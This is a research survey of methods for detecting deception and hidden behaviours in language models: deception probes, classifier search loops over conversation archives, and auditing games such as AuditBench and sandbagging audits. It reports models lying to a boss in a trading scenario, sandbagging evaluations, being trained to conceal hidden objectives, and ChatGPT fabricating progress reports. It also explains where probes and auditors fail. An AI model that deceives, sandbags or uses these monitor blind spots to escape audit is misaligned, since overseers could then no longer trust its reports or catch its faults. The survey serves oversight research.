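The tests used replies that models had written themselves. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report an AUC above 0.96 for the probe on tests such as these. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, cites a figure of 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B.

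Apollo also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to replicate this at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match the figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. It should have averaged the token scores within each reply first, then set the threshold at the value that 1% of those averages exceeded. With the correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies, so the original threshold must have been too low and the real false-alarm rate above 1%. The mistake didn't affect the ranking or the AUC, because neither depends on a threshold.

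The probe's other errors do affect the ranking. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the original work found that combining token scores caused errors and that some completely honest replies scored high. A follow-up by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) found that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues add an example in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe scores the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with instructions about outright lying scores it correctly. The team suspects the standard probe treats honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

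### Lies unlike the exemplars

A probe used to search real transcripts has to detect lies that differ from its training examples. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test this, using 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report that probes trained on instruction pairs had near-chance balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed) on most of the benchmark's seven datasets, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. In the hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although it has been shown to know them. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.12 there, so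 it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the lies well but flagged none of them at the same threshold.

Results in other studies range from perfect transfer to reversed rankings. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B told on instruction with lies it told only because the scenario gave it a reason to. Ying and colleagues tested probes on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science question and agrees with a user who claims expertise. Kumar trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models and tested them on several datasets, including MASK, a public test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The strongest results come from *Rift* (2026), where a probe trained only on English lies also worked in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and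 German.

| Exemplars | Test | AUC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| English lies | Lies in four other languages | 1.000 | *Rift* |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 | Luikham |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.918 | Luikham |
| True and false statements | Sycophantic lies | about 0.55 | Ying and colleagues |
| Lies told in role-play | MASK, Gemma 3 4B | 0.854 | Kumar |
| Lies told in role-play | MASK, Gemma 3 27B | 0.222 | Kumar |
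| Instructed false answers | MASK, Gemma 3 27B | 0.147 | Kumar |

*Rift* changes the language but not the kind of lie. It also reports transfer between role-play and a bluffing game, but both involve instructions to deceive, and its controls for reply length gave mixed results. Kumar's exact figures also need some caution, because the six transfer scores for the 27B model average 0.42, while Kumar's summary of the same comparison gives 0.60. Both are far below the near-perfect scores that each probe achieved on its own kind of lie.

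Ying and colleagues explain much of this variation by the angle between probes, provided the angle takes account of how activations actually vary. If u and v are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, their adjusted cosine is:

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This measure gives little weight to axes along which the activations barely vary, since those cannot change the ranking much. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Computing it requires a probe already trained on the target kind of lie, so a team can use it to explain a failure but not to predict one on lies for which it has no examples.

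A probe may transfer poorly for several reasons. A model that deceives because it was told to may be in a different state from one that deceives for some other reason. Some of the replies labelled deceptive may not be attempts to deceive. Or the probe may have learned a topic, style or choice of words that accompanied deception in its training examples. Each cause needs a different remedy, and some newer studies include controls that help separate them.

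### When the exemplars follow instructions

Models don't always succeed in lying when told to. In Kumar's main dataset, between 29% and 41% of the replies labelled deceptive gave the correct answer anyway. If the probe detected lies, it should have scored these replies lower than the successful lies. But it separated both groups from honest replies almost perfectly, with AUCs of 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for failed ones in the 27B model. The probe had evidently learned to recognise that the model had been told to deceive, whatever the model then said.

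Kumar points out that the probe could still be detecting an intention to deceive, and that a monitor for such intentions would be useful. But it could equally be detecting a trace of the instruction that has little to do with intention, and a deceptive model in real use may have no such instruction.

Luikham's comparison is more encouraging. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. Probes trained on instructed lies ranked spontaneous ones fairly well but often misidentified their type, labelling only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions correctly. Probes trained on spontaneous lies transferred better, ranking instructed ones almost perfectly. Luikham suggests that the subtler traces of spontaneous deception may generalise better. Another possible reason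 is that a judge model assigned the spontaneous labels by reading each reply, so the probe had less opportunity to learn features of a particular instruction. The study covers one model, and a different model wrote the scenarios.

Cooney and colleagues tried to separate the effect of instructions from the effect of the behaviour. They fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One type, for example, treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. The Apollo probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the original models told ordinary prompted lies, but only 0.52, barely above chance, on the fine-tuned models.

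The Apollo probe also scored near chance when the team gave the original models a system prompt describing the same secret about gender. The drop is therefore not just a failure to transfer from instructed to trained lying, because the probe works poorly on this kind of secret even when an instruction produces it.

A second probe, designed by Cooney and colleagues, gave a different result. It reads the model's activations as the model answers yes or no to whether it lied in its last message. Its training examples included both lies the model then admitted and lies it stood by. Balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the prompted secret, but the median across all the fine-tuned models was 0.65. In this case, fine-tuning itself probably did weaken the signal. Two probes can fail on the same models for different reasons, which a benchmark's final score alone would not show.

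### When the labels do not establish intent

Deception is harder to label than wrong advice about car maintenance, which an expert can check, because its harm depends on what the model believed and was trying to do. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Chughtai also co-wrote the Apollo paper.

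Deception can be a reflex or a strategy, a distinction borrowed from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum than the poker player. Anthropic's sleeper agents may also have learned only a reflex. If reflexes and strategies work differently inside a model, a probe could work perfectly on one and fail on the other.

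Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false statement is deceptive. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility may have had a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. An actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool the audience. Smith and colleagues raise the same question about the trading-bot test, because the prompt asks the model to play Alpha and the only person deceived is a character in the scenario.

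Sometimes a simpler explanation is visible in the reply. In an early version of a *Liars' Bench* dataset, prompts included a question about modifying a virus, a warning that the correct answer would help to build a bioweapon, and a demand for a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which the dataset's rule would count as a lie, but then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while obeying the demand for a letter.

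A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Gemini dropped it more readily when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. Calling the claim a lie in the first case assumes that Gemini still believed it was Gemini.

*Liars' Bench* limits its target to statements the model believes to be false, which requires evidence of belief but not proof of intent. Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of belief in their models' written reasoning and in indirect tests. They asked the models that treated every user as a woman to translate a first-person English passage into French, whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. In one example, the model chose the feminine forms, then denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Across such tests, the newer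 of the two Qwen models acted on its hidden belief about gender 78% of the time, and the older one 60%.

The team kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. This makes it more likely that the denials were lies and that the probes missed them, but it also limits the test to lies that are visible in the reasoning. The selection partly explains why another language model, which read the reasoning as well as the replies, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the same models.

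Changing the definition of a lie can reverse which statements a probe is expected to flag. Ying and colleagues built a test in which the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, and they counted *true* statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55. Someone who thinks a true statement can't be a lie would not call this a failure.

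### When the probe learns style or wording

Instructions to lie can change a model's tone as well as its honesty. Kumar tested for this by asking models to answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, both when lying and when telling the truth. In the 27B model, a probe's AUC fell from 0.993 on plain text to an average of 0.485 on the styled answers, which is no better than chance.

Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four, where its average AUC was 0.983. Kumar concludes that the original failure came from narrow training data, but the new probe also used a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained only on plain text already scored 0.921 on the same four unseen styles. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer, and the varied training data accounts for the rise from 0.921 to 0.983.

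Kumar also checked whether the probe was only detecting the model's uncertainty about the next word. Removing the part of the score that uncertainty could explain changed the AUC by at most 0.004, so uncertainty was not the confound. The probe may still have learned some lasting effect of the instruction rather than deception.

Al Zami and colleagues used a stricter control for wording. They built directions by having a model play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations for each. None of the published deceptive characters denied knowing something, so they added four who did, along with six honest counterparts. The new direction ranked false denials in *Liars' Bench* better than the old one. But almost all the lies in that dataset were denials (125 out of 139 for Llama), and checking whether a reply denied knowledge, without using activations,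 gave an AUC of 0.916.

The team therefore compared only replies consisting of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. With the wording fixed, the three main character-based directions did no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions often do. On Gemma they only reached the edge of the random range, and on Mistral one of them exceeded it. The earlier improvement had come mostly from the wording of denials.

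A direction based on whether the model knew the answer did better. The team asked 60 general questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They supplied the same denials after both sets and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

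A text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, so the two groups in the contrast set still differed in topic or form. With a second set of more closely matched questions, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86%, and the new direction passed all 11 tests the team had set in advance. This supports the idea that the direction tracks knowledge, at least in Llama, though it may track a mixture of knowledge and question type.

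### The case for using probes anyway

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope for lie detectors from a weak one. The strong hope is that a detector could justify, with high confidence, a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal", which they consider well out of reach. They find it plausible that detectors could meet the weak hope of helping auditors find things worth investigating, even if the detectors respond to general misbehaviour rather than lying as such.

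The Apollo probe ranked the fine-tuned models' replies better than its balanced accuracy suggests, with an AUC of 0.75. If the scores for honest replies and lies were both normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of honest replies would catch about 8.5% of lies. In a pool of 10,000 replies with 20 lies, it would flag about a hundred replies, of which roughly two would be lies. That is about eight times the rate in a random sample.

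Probes also take little compute, since each score is just a weighted sum of activations the model has already computed, and they can use information that isn't in the text. In *Liars' Bench*, a language model reading the transcripts was the strongest detector overall, but it couldn't recognise false denials of knowledge, because true and false denials look the same in a transcript.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend training a probe for the particular deception a team is worried about. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements. The standard instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689 over ten test sets. The best single replacement raised it to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each test set raised it to 0.797.

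The last figure is optimistic because the team chose each probe by its results on the same data used to score it. When they chose probes using half the data and tested them on the other half, the chosen probe ranked first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial examples of 16 known types of deception, the matching probe beat the standard probe for 12 types. Matching the probe to the type of deception therefore helps, but a team has to know which type it is looking for.

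Training on more varied examples might reduce that dependence. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, and it did well on every one, including sycophantic lies. So a single direction can work for all of them, but this probe had trained on examples from each. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that mixing fabrications, exaggerations and omissions did not automatically help and could blur the signal. When Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training data for the Apollo probe, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

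Smith and colleagues object that nobody can yet show that probes trained on simple lies work on strategic ones, though they don't claim that the probes will fail. A developer would need such evidence before pausing a deployment because of a high score. A reviewer needs less evidence to use the scores to choose which transcripts to read. If a suspicious denial ranks near the top, the reviewer can ask the model the same question again without the pressure to lie. If the model then answers correctly, the denial was probably a lie, unless the original prompt had also changed what the model believed.

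## Searching real conversations for more failures like the known ones

Each time a reviewer confirms that a suspicious reply was a lie, the team gains another known-bad example. A team with a large archive of conversations can review the highest-scoring ones, add the verdicts to the training data, retrain the classifier and search again, whereas a probe trained only once doesn't use the new examples.

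OpenAI has a tool for this called LASER, short for Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively. OpenAI describes it as a way of evaluating safety more efficiently, in which logistic classifiers and reasoning models together identify the data most worth evaluating. Embeddings are vectors that represent whole texts or images, placed so that similar items lie close together. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Judging by its name, LASER belongs to a family of search loops that generally work like this:

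1. Turn every conversation into an embedding.
2. Train a logistic regression classifier on a few known failures and some harmless conversations.
3. Score the remaining conversations and send a batch of them, usually the highest-scoring, to a slower and more careful judge.
4. Add the judge's verdicts to the training data and return to step 2.

The classifier needs only a weighted sum for each conversation, whereas a reasoning model has to process its full text. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a related setup, in which small, fast classifiers determine which content a model called Safety Reasoner assesses.

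### The loop's record on images

The idea predates ChatGPT. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) tested such a loop on photographs. Each search began with five images of a rare concept and 95 random images without it. In every round, the loop picked 100 more images, got their labels and retrained a logistic regression classifier, stopping at 2,000 labelled images.

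The first test used 639,906 images from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, and 450 concepts that each appeared in 0.1% to 0.2% of the images. When the loop always picked the images most likely to show a concept, it found on average 74% of all the images that showed it. A random sample of 2,000 images would have contained about 0.3% of them.

For very large pools, the team introduced a shortcut. In each round, they scored only the nearest neighbours of images they had already labelled, instead of every image. On ImageNet, this reduced the pool to 6% of its size, while recall (the share of the concept's images that the loop found) fell only from 74.5% to 74.2%. In a pool of 10 billion images, the loop scored less than 0.1% of the data and still collected about a hundred times as many examples as random sampling.

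Recall was much lower, about 35%, on OpenImages, a collection of 6.8 million photographs with rarer concepts. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the most common concepts had several thousand images each and the loop could label only 2,000. The labels were also incomplete. But the examples were more scattered too, and Coleman and colleagues got much better classifiers for "monster truck" and "blackberry" than for "meal" and "electric blue".

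AI failures probably vary in the same way. Conversations in which an assistant promises to finish a job overnight may lie close together, like pictures of monster trucks. Dishonesty is more like "meal", a category whose members may have little in common on the surface. A loop that starts from five examples of dishonesty may find many more of one kind and none of the others.

### How the search narrows

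In the ImageNet test, the researchers knew how many images of each concept existed, so they could measure recall directly. A safety team doesn't know how many failures its archive contains, but it can hide some known failures and count how many the loop recovers. This only measures recall for the kinds of failure the team already knows.

Suppose a million conversations contain 100 failures that resemble the exemplars and 100 that don't. The loop finds 90 of the failures that resemble the exemplars and none of the others. A test with hidden exemplars would estimate recall at about 90%, but the true recall is 45%, because the loop has found only 90 of the 200 failures.

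More rounds of searching may not help the team find a different kind of failure. For example, suppose failures of the first kind are at (1, 0), failures of the second kind are at (0, 1) and harmless conversations are at (0, 0). A difference-of-means classifier trained on the first kind has the weights (1, 0), so it gives the second kind a score of 0, the same as a harmless conversation. Finding another 90 failures at (1, 0) doesn't change the average, so the weights stay the same. The team has more confirmed cases and a more stable classifier, but the second kind is as hard to find as before.

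Even if the judge sees one failure of the second kind, adding it to the existing exemplars does little to help find others like it. With nine exemplars of the first kind and one of the second, the weights become (0.9, 0.1). The second kind then scores 0.1, which ordinary variation among harmless conversations could easily exceed. A separate classifier for the new kind would have the weights (0, 1) and score it 1. Coleman and colleagues ran a separate search for each concept, and a team that finds a new kind of failure should probably do the same.

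Another option is to send the judge the items the classifier is least sure about, those with a probability near one half. On ImageNet, this found fewer examples (57% instead of 74%) but produced an equally good classifier. On the 10 billion images, it produced a better one. Picking the likeliest images trained the classifier poorly there, probably because many were near-duplicates that added little information.

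Choosing the cases the classifier is uncertain about explores the edges of a known kind of failure. Neither this nor choosing the most likely failures will find a different kind that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. Coleman and colleagues also tried a method that spreads its choices across the whole pool, and it never did better than random sampling. Rare concepts make up so little of the pool that most examples chosen this way are of something else.

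### What random samples and reweighting can repair

A random sample doesn't depend on the classifier, so a failure of either kind is equally likely to be included. In the example, a random sample of 10,000 conversations, or 1% of the pool, would contain one failure of the second kind on average, but has about a 37% chance of containing none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would need to review nearly 30,000 conversations.

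That is a lot of reading for one example, but one is enough to start a second search. A reasoning model judging whether conversations resemble the known failures will miss a new kind of failure even when it appears in the random sample. For that sample, the judge needs a broader question, such as whether the assistant did anything wrong.

Random sampling also helps a team estimate how common failures are. Suppose the loop's 90 failures came from 10,000 reviewed conversations, a rate of 0.9%. The rate in the whole pool is 200 in a million, or 0.02%. The rate among reviewed conversations is 45 times higher because the loop chose conversations that looked bad.

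Reweighting corrects for this by counting each failure as 1 divided by its conversation's chance of selection. Say the team reviews those 10,000 conversations and a random 10,000 of the other 990,000. A failure from the first group counts once. A conversation in the rest had a 1 in 99 chance of selection, so a failure found there counts 99 times. The rest contains 110 failures, 10 of the first kind and 100 of the second, and the estimate depends on how many of them turn up in the random part:

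| Failures in the random part | Chance of this result | Estimated total | Estimated recall of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 90 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 189 | 48% |
| 2 | 20% | 288 | 31% |

The estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off, and a third of the time the team would conclude that it had found everything. A larger random sample narrows the range of estimates.

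Reweighting can't correct for reviewing only the top of the list. It divides by each conversation's chance of selection, which was zero for conversations further down. The team also has to review some low-scoring conversations, chosen at random.

OpenAI has also used real conversations to estimate how often a new model will fail, in a method called Deployment Simulation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, researchers keep the earlier messages of a real conversation and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They count the failures to predict the failure rate, then compare that prediction with real traffic after release. OpenAI found that WildChat, a public collection of conversations, also gave surprisingly accurate predictions, although it was two to three years older than the traffic being predicted. When a task involves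 software tools, the researchers have to simulate the tools' responses, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the task is artificial and change how the model behaves.

### Starting from users' reactions

Failures unlike the known ones do occur. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. A search based on known examples would have had no examples of these failures to work from until someone noticed the first case.

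*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search at OpenAI that doesn't need an example of the failure. It assumes that people tend to react, knowingly or not, when an assistant fails to help them. Reasoning models search ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow this, for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. The models then check whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and group the problems they find into common themes.

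Some users complained outright. One had felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, described a different earthquake and kept defending its answer when the user questioned it. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT had promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and had made up progress reports. In a third case, ChatGPT wrote an Excel macro that deleted whole rows, though the user might have meant only certain cells. The mistake became clear only when the user reported losing all their data, so a judge who saw only the request and the code could easily have missed it.

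Other problems were visible only over a whole conversation. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, when it could have taken the next step. One such question would be harmless, so a search that scored each reply separately would probably miss the pattern, however good its examples were.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a useful signal, but reading only the conversations where it worsened can miss most violations. Suppose mood worsens in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation compared with 1% of the rest. Reading the 100 would find two violations and miss the nine in the other 900.

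The judging models also matter, because people get annoyed for reasons unrelated to the assistant, or because it rightly refused a request. Sheahan tested judges on a mixture of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 detected misalignment better than the older reasoning models o3 and o1, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. But problems were more common in this test than in real traffic, so a larger share of the judges' flags would be false alarms in practice.

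As a further check, Sheahan used the method to compare three versions of ChatGPT's model. Without any list of problems to look for, the judges noted that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These findings agreed with release notes and comments on social media. But users had already noticed and publicly discussed many of these differences, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether the method can find harms that users miss.

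### Harms that nobody complains about

A search based on users' reactions misses failures that leave the user content. Someone may be pleased when the assistant endorses a false belief or gives confident medical advice that proves wrong only months later. The failure may also harm someone other than the user. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges flagged the conversation because the message described the sender's distress, which they took as a sign that the user was upset. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch"; the judges might have missed a cheerfully worded scam.

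Sheahan reports that the judges also found some problems that users seemed unable to notice. The bias remains, though, because the judges looked for a cause only after the user's mood had worsened for some reason.

The two kinds of search can partly make up for each other's gaps. Once a complaint has led a team to the destructive Excel macro, the team can use that conversation as an exemplar and search for similar code given to users who didn't complain. The embeddings should cover the conversation only up to and including the assistant's reply. If they also include the user's angry response, the classifier may learn to recognise anger, and the cases without complaints will rank low again.

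Neither search helps with a failure that hasn't yet happened in real use. OpenAI therefore also has AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour by changing a model's tasks and surroundings and adapting to its responses. OpenAI says these agents have caught models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A user who received records that looked complete would have had no reason to complain.

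## Audits in which the hidden behaviour is not known beforehand

The searches described so far all started from a sign of trouble, such as a confirmed lie, a model already known to misbehave or an annoyed user. An auditor checking a new model before release may have none of these. The model may be harmless, or it may have a habit that nobody has thought to look for, so the auditor has no known-bad examples to compare suspect behaviours with.

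Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team trains an odd or harmful behaviour into a model and a second team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In Marks and colleagues' *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. But a game with one model and four teams gives little evidence about which tools helped, and the teams can't play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* instead uses an AI agent as the auditor and gives it many models to audit.

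### The models and the scoring

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and withholding information when a user might harm animals. The team trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total.

The team trained two of the four models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the team trained them further not to confess. In each pair, one model learned only from examples of successful concealment, while the other learned by KTO, a stronger method that also uses confessions as examples of what to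 avoid.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is auditing, and in most runs it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model checks whether any of them is right. The team ran this 16 times for each combination of model and tool. With ten guesses, the agent may sometimes be right by luck, so it is more useful to compare each tool's results with those of an agent that can only chat.

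### Ranking features by activity alone

One of the tools uses a sparse autoencoder. It has no known-bad examples to compare features with, so it ranks them by activity. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 general prompts of the kind an investigator might start with, and kept the 50 most active features at every token. If the prompts averaged 40 tokens, this would produce 100,000 entries per model.

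Claude Haiku 4.5 then shortened the list in two steps. It first discarded features for low-level matters such as syntax. It then scored how well the features active at each token fitted a common theme. The tool dropped every token that scored below 0.4, on the assumption that a group of unrelated features is probably noise.

Neither filter selects for harm, so a token whose features all concerned cooking would pass as easily as one whose features all concerned deceiving users. The ranking has a similar weakness, because the most active features tend to describe the input text, and many would be just as active in an unmodified Llama. Wang and colleagues could rank GPT-4o's features by how much their activation had increased from the original model, but the AuditBench tool examines only the model under audit.

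### Success with and without the tools

With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The SAE tool and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into likely next words, gave little benefit on any type of model.

The team tested three more interpretability tools. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The remaining two steer the model, one towards honesty and the other towards the kind of reply in which it might confess. The benefit of the five tools, taken together, depended on how the team had trained the model being audited:

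| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Average change in success rate with an interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Simpler method | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Simpler method | less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

In the best tools, a second language model writes up to 100 varied openings, the audited model continues them, and the agent reads the results. None of these tools uses the model's activations. The openings can be raw text (58.0% success), conversations in which the audited model has to write the user's next message (53.2%), or the first words of the assistant's reply (51.6%). When the agent had to write the openings itself, all three techniques scored about the same as chat alone.

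Even these tools worked mainly on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

The SAE tool did have one clear success. One document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brings up specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, it found the behaviour in 8 runs, after seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government and asking about AI policy. This model was one of the 12 on which the team had tuned the tools, including the 0.4 cut-off, so the result may slightly overstate how well the tool works. The agent found the same behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with two of the tools that generate openings.

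### Evidence that did not lead to the answer

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. The simplest is that agents often don't use their tools. In two thirds of the runs where raw text completion was available, the agent never used it.

Another reason is that evidence is easier to recognise when one already knows the answer. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the results that the tests expect. The SAE tool picked out a relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. A better ranking would not have helped in that case, because the agents already had a useful clue.

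The third reason is that a tool can draw the agent away from a search that would have succeeded. The clearest example is Petri, an auditing program that acts out scenarios with a model and has another language model judge the transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its 106 standard scenarios three times on each model, producing about 318 transcripts per model. They ranked the transcripts by how concerning and how bizarre the judge found them, and gave the agent the top 50.

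Of the tools in AuditBench, the Petri summaries come closest to ranking by resemblance to known-bad examples, since most of Petri's standard scenarios give the model a chance to commit the sort of high-stakes sabotage that researchers already worry about. Overall success fell from 35.5% when the agent could only chat with the model to 30.9% when it also had the summaries. The agent got better at finding a model that defers to users when they are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at finding one with a concern for animal welfare (37 runs, down from 60). Agents that read the summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often. Half of them used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised.

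Steering the models towards honesty reduced the agent's success rate more, to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these false confessions. Both tools were built around familiar kinds of misbehaviour, and both made the agent worse at finding other kinds.

### Behaviour unlike the exemplars, and behaviour ranked too low

When a ranking misses a harmful behaviour, the behaviour may resemble none of the known-bad examples, or it may resemble them less than many harmless candidates do. These two failures need different remedies, but a reviewer who sees only a top 50 with nothing harmful in it can't tell which one occurred.

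Suppose an auditor ranks 100,000 harmless features and one harmful one, and the harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the harmful feature is unlike every exemplar, its expected score is also 0, and about 50,000 harmless features will rank above it. If it resembles the exemplars, it might score 3, but about 135 harmless features (0.13%) will still rank above it, and an auditor who reads only the top 50 will miss it.

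If the auditor averages every score over four independent sets of prompts, the noise halves, so the feature that scores 3 is now six standard deviations above the average and almost certainly ranks first. The feature that scores 0 stays in the middle of the list however many prompts the auditor adds. To find it, the auditor needs new exemplars or a search that doesn't use exemplars. Averaging also fails when harmless features score high for a reason that persists across prompt sets, such as topic. In that case, the auditor needs a contrast set.

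In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on tests. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits designed to arouse suspicion. A blue team that didn't know which models were sandbagging classified only one of the five correctly, and two after it was allowed to train the models. Its most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer and see whether its test scores jumped, but harmless models sometimes improved too.

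The blue team had no SAEs during the game. Afterwards, researchers who knew the answers ranked the two sandbagging models' features by how strongly and how often each was active during the tests. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal ranked near the top. Similar features were less common near the top of the original Llama's list.

A more telling feature, automatically described as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", never reached the top of the ranking. In a sandbagging model named Cedar, it was much more active during tests than in ordinary chat, and this increase was larger than in the original Llama or in Cedar when a password switched the sandbagging off. But its activity in ordinary chat was unusually low, so it did not stand out even after the increase. The activations contained the relevant information, but the score ranked the feature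 too low.

Ranking features by how much they rose from chat to tests would have favoured this one, but it would also have produced false alarms. In the original Llama, the most active feature during tests was one for explaining why the assistant can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything. That feature was not among the top 20 in ordinary chat, so it had risen too. An auditor could easily have mistaken it for evidence that a harmless model was sandbagging.

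The blue team's deception probes, trained much as Apollo's were, showed the other failure. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the results. The probes were no use on the second sandbagging model, Oak, which underperforms only on hacking puzzles, often by writing its commands in the wrong format. The red team had included tasks like these because a model can fail them without saying anything untrue, which makes its behaviour unlike the examples the probes were trained on. Oak's habit of using double negatives may also have contributed to the failure, since it set off the probes and may have interfered with their training.

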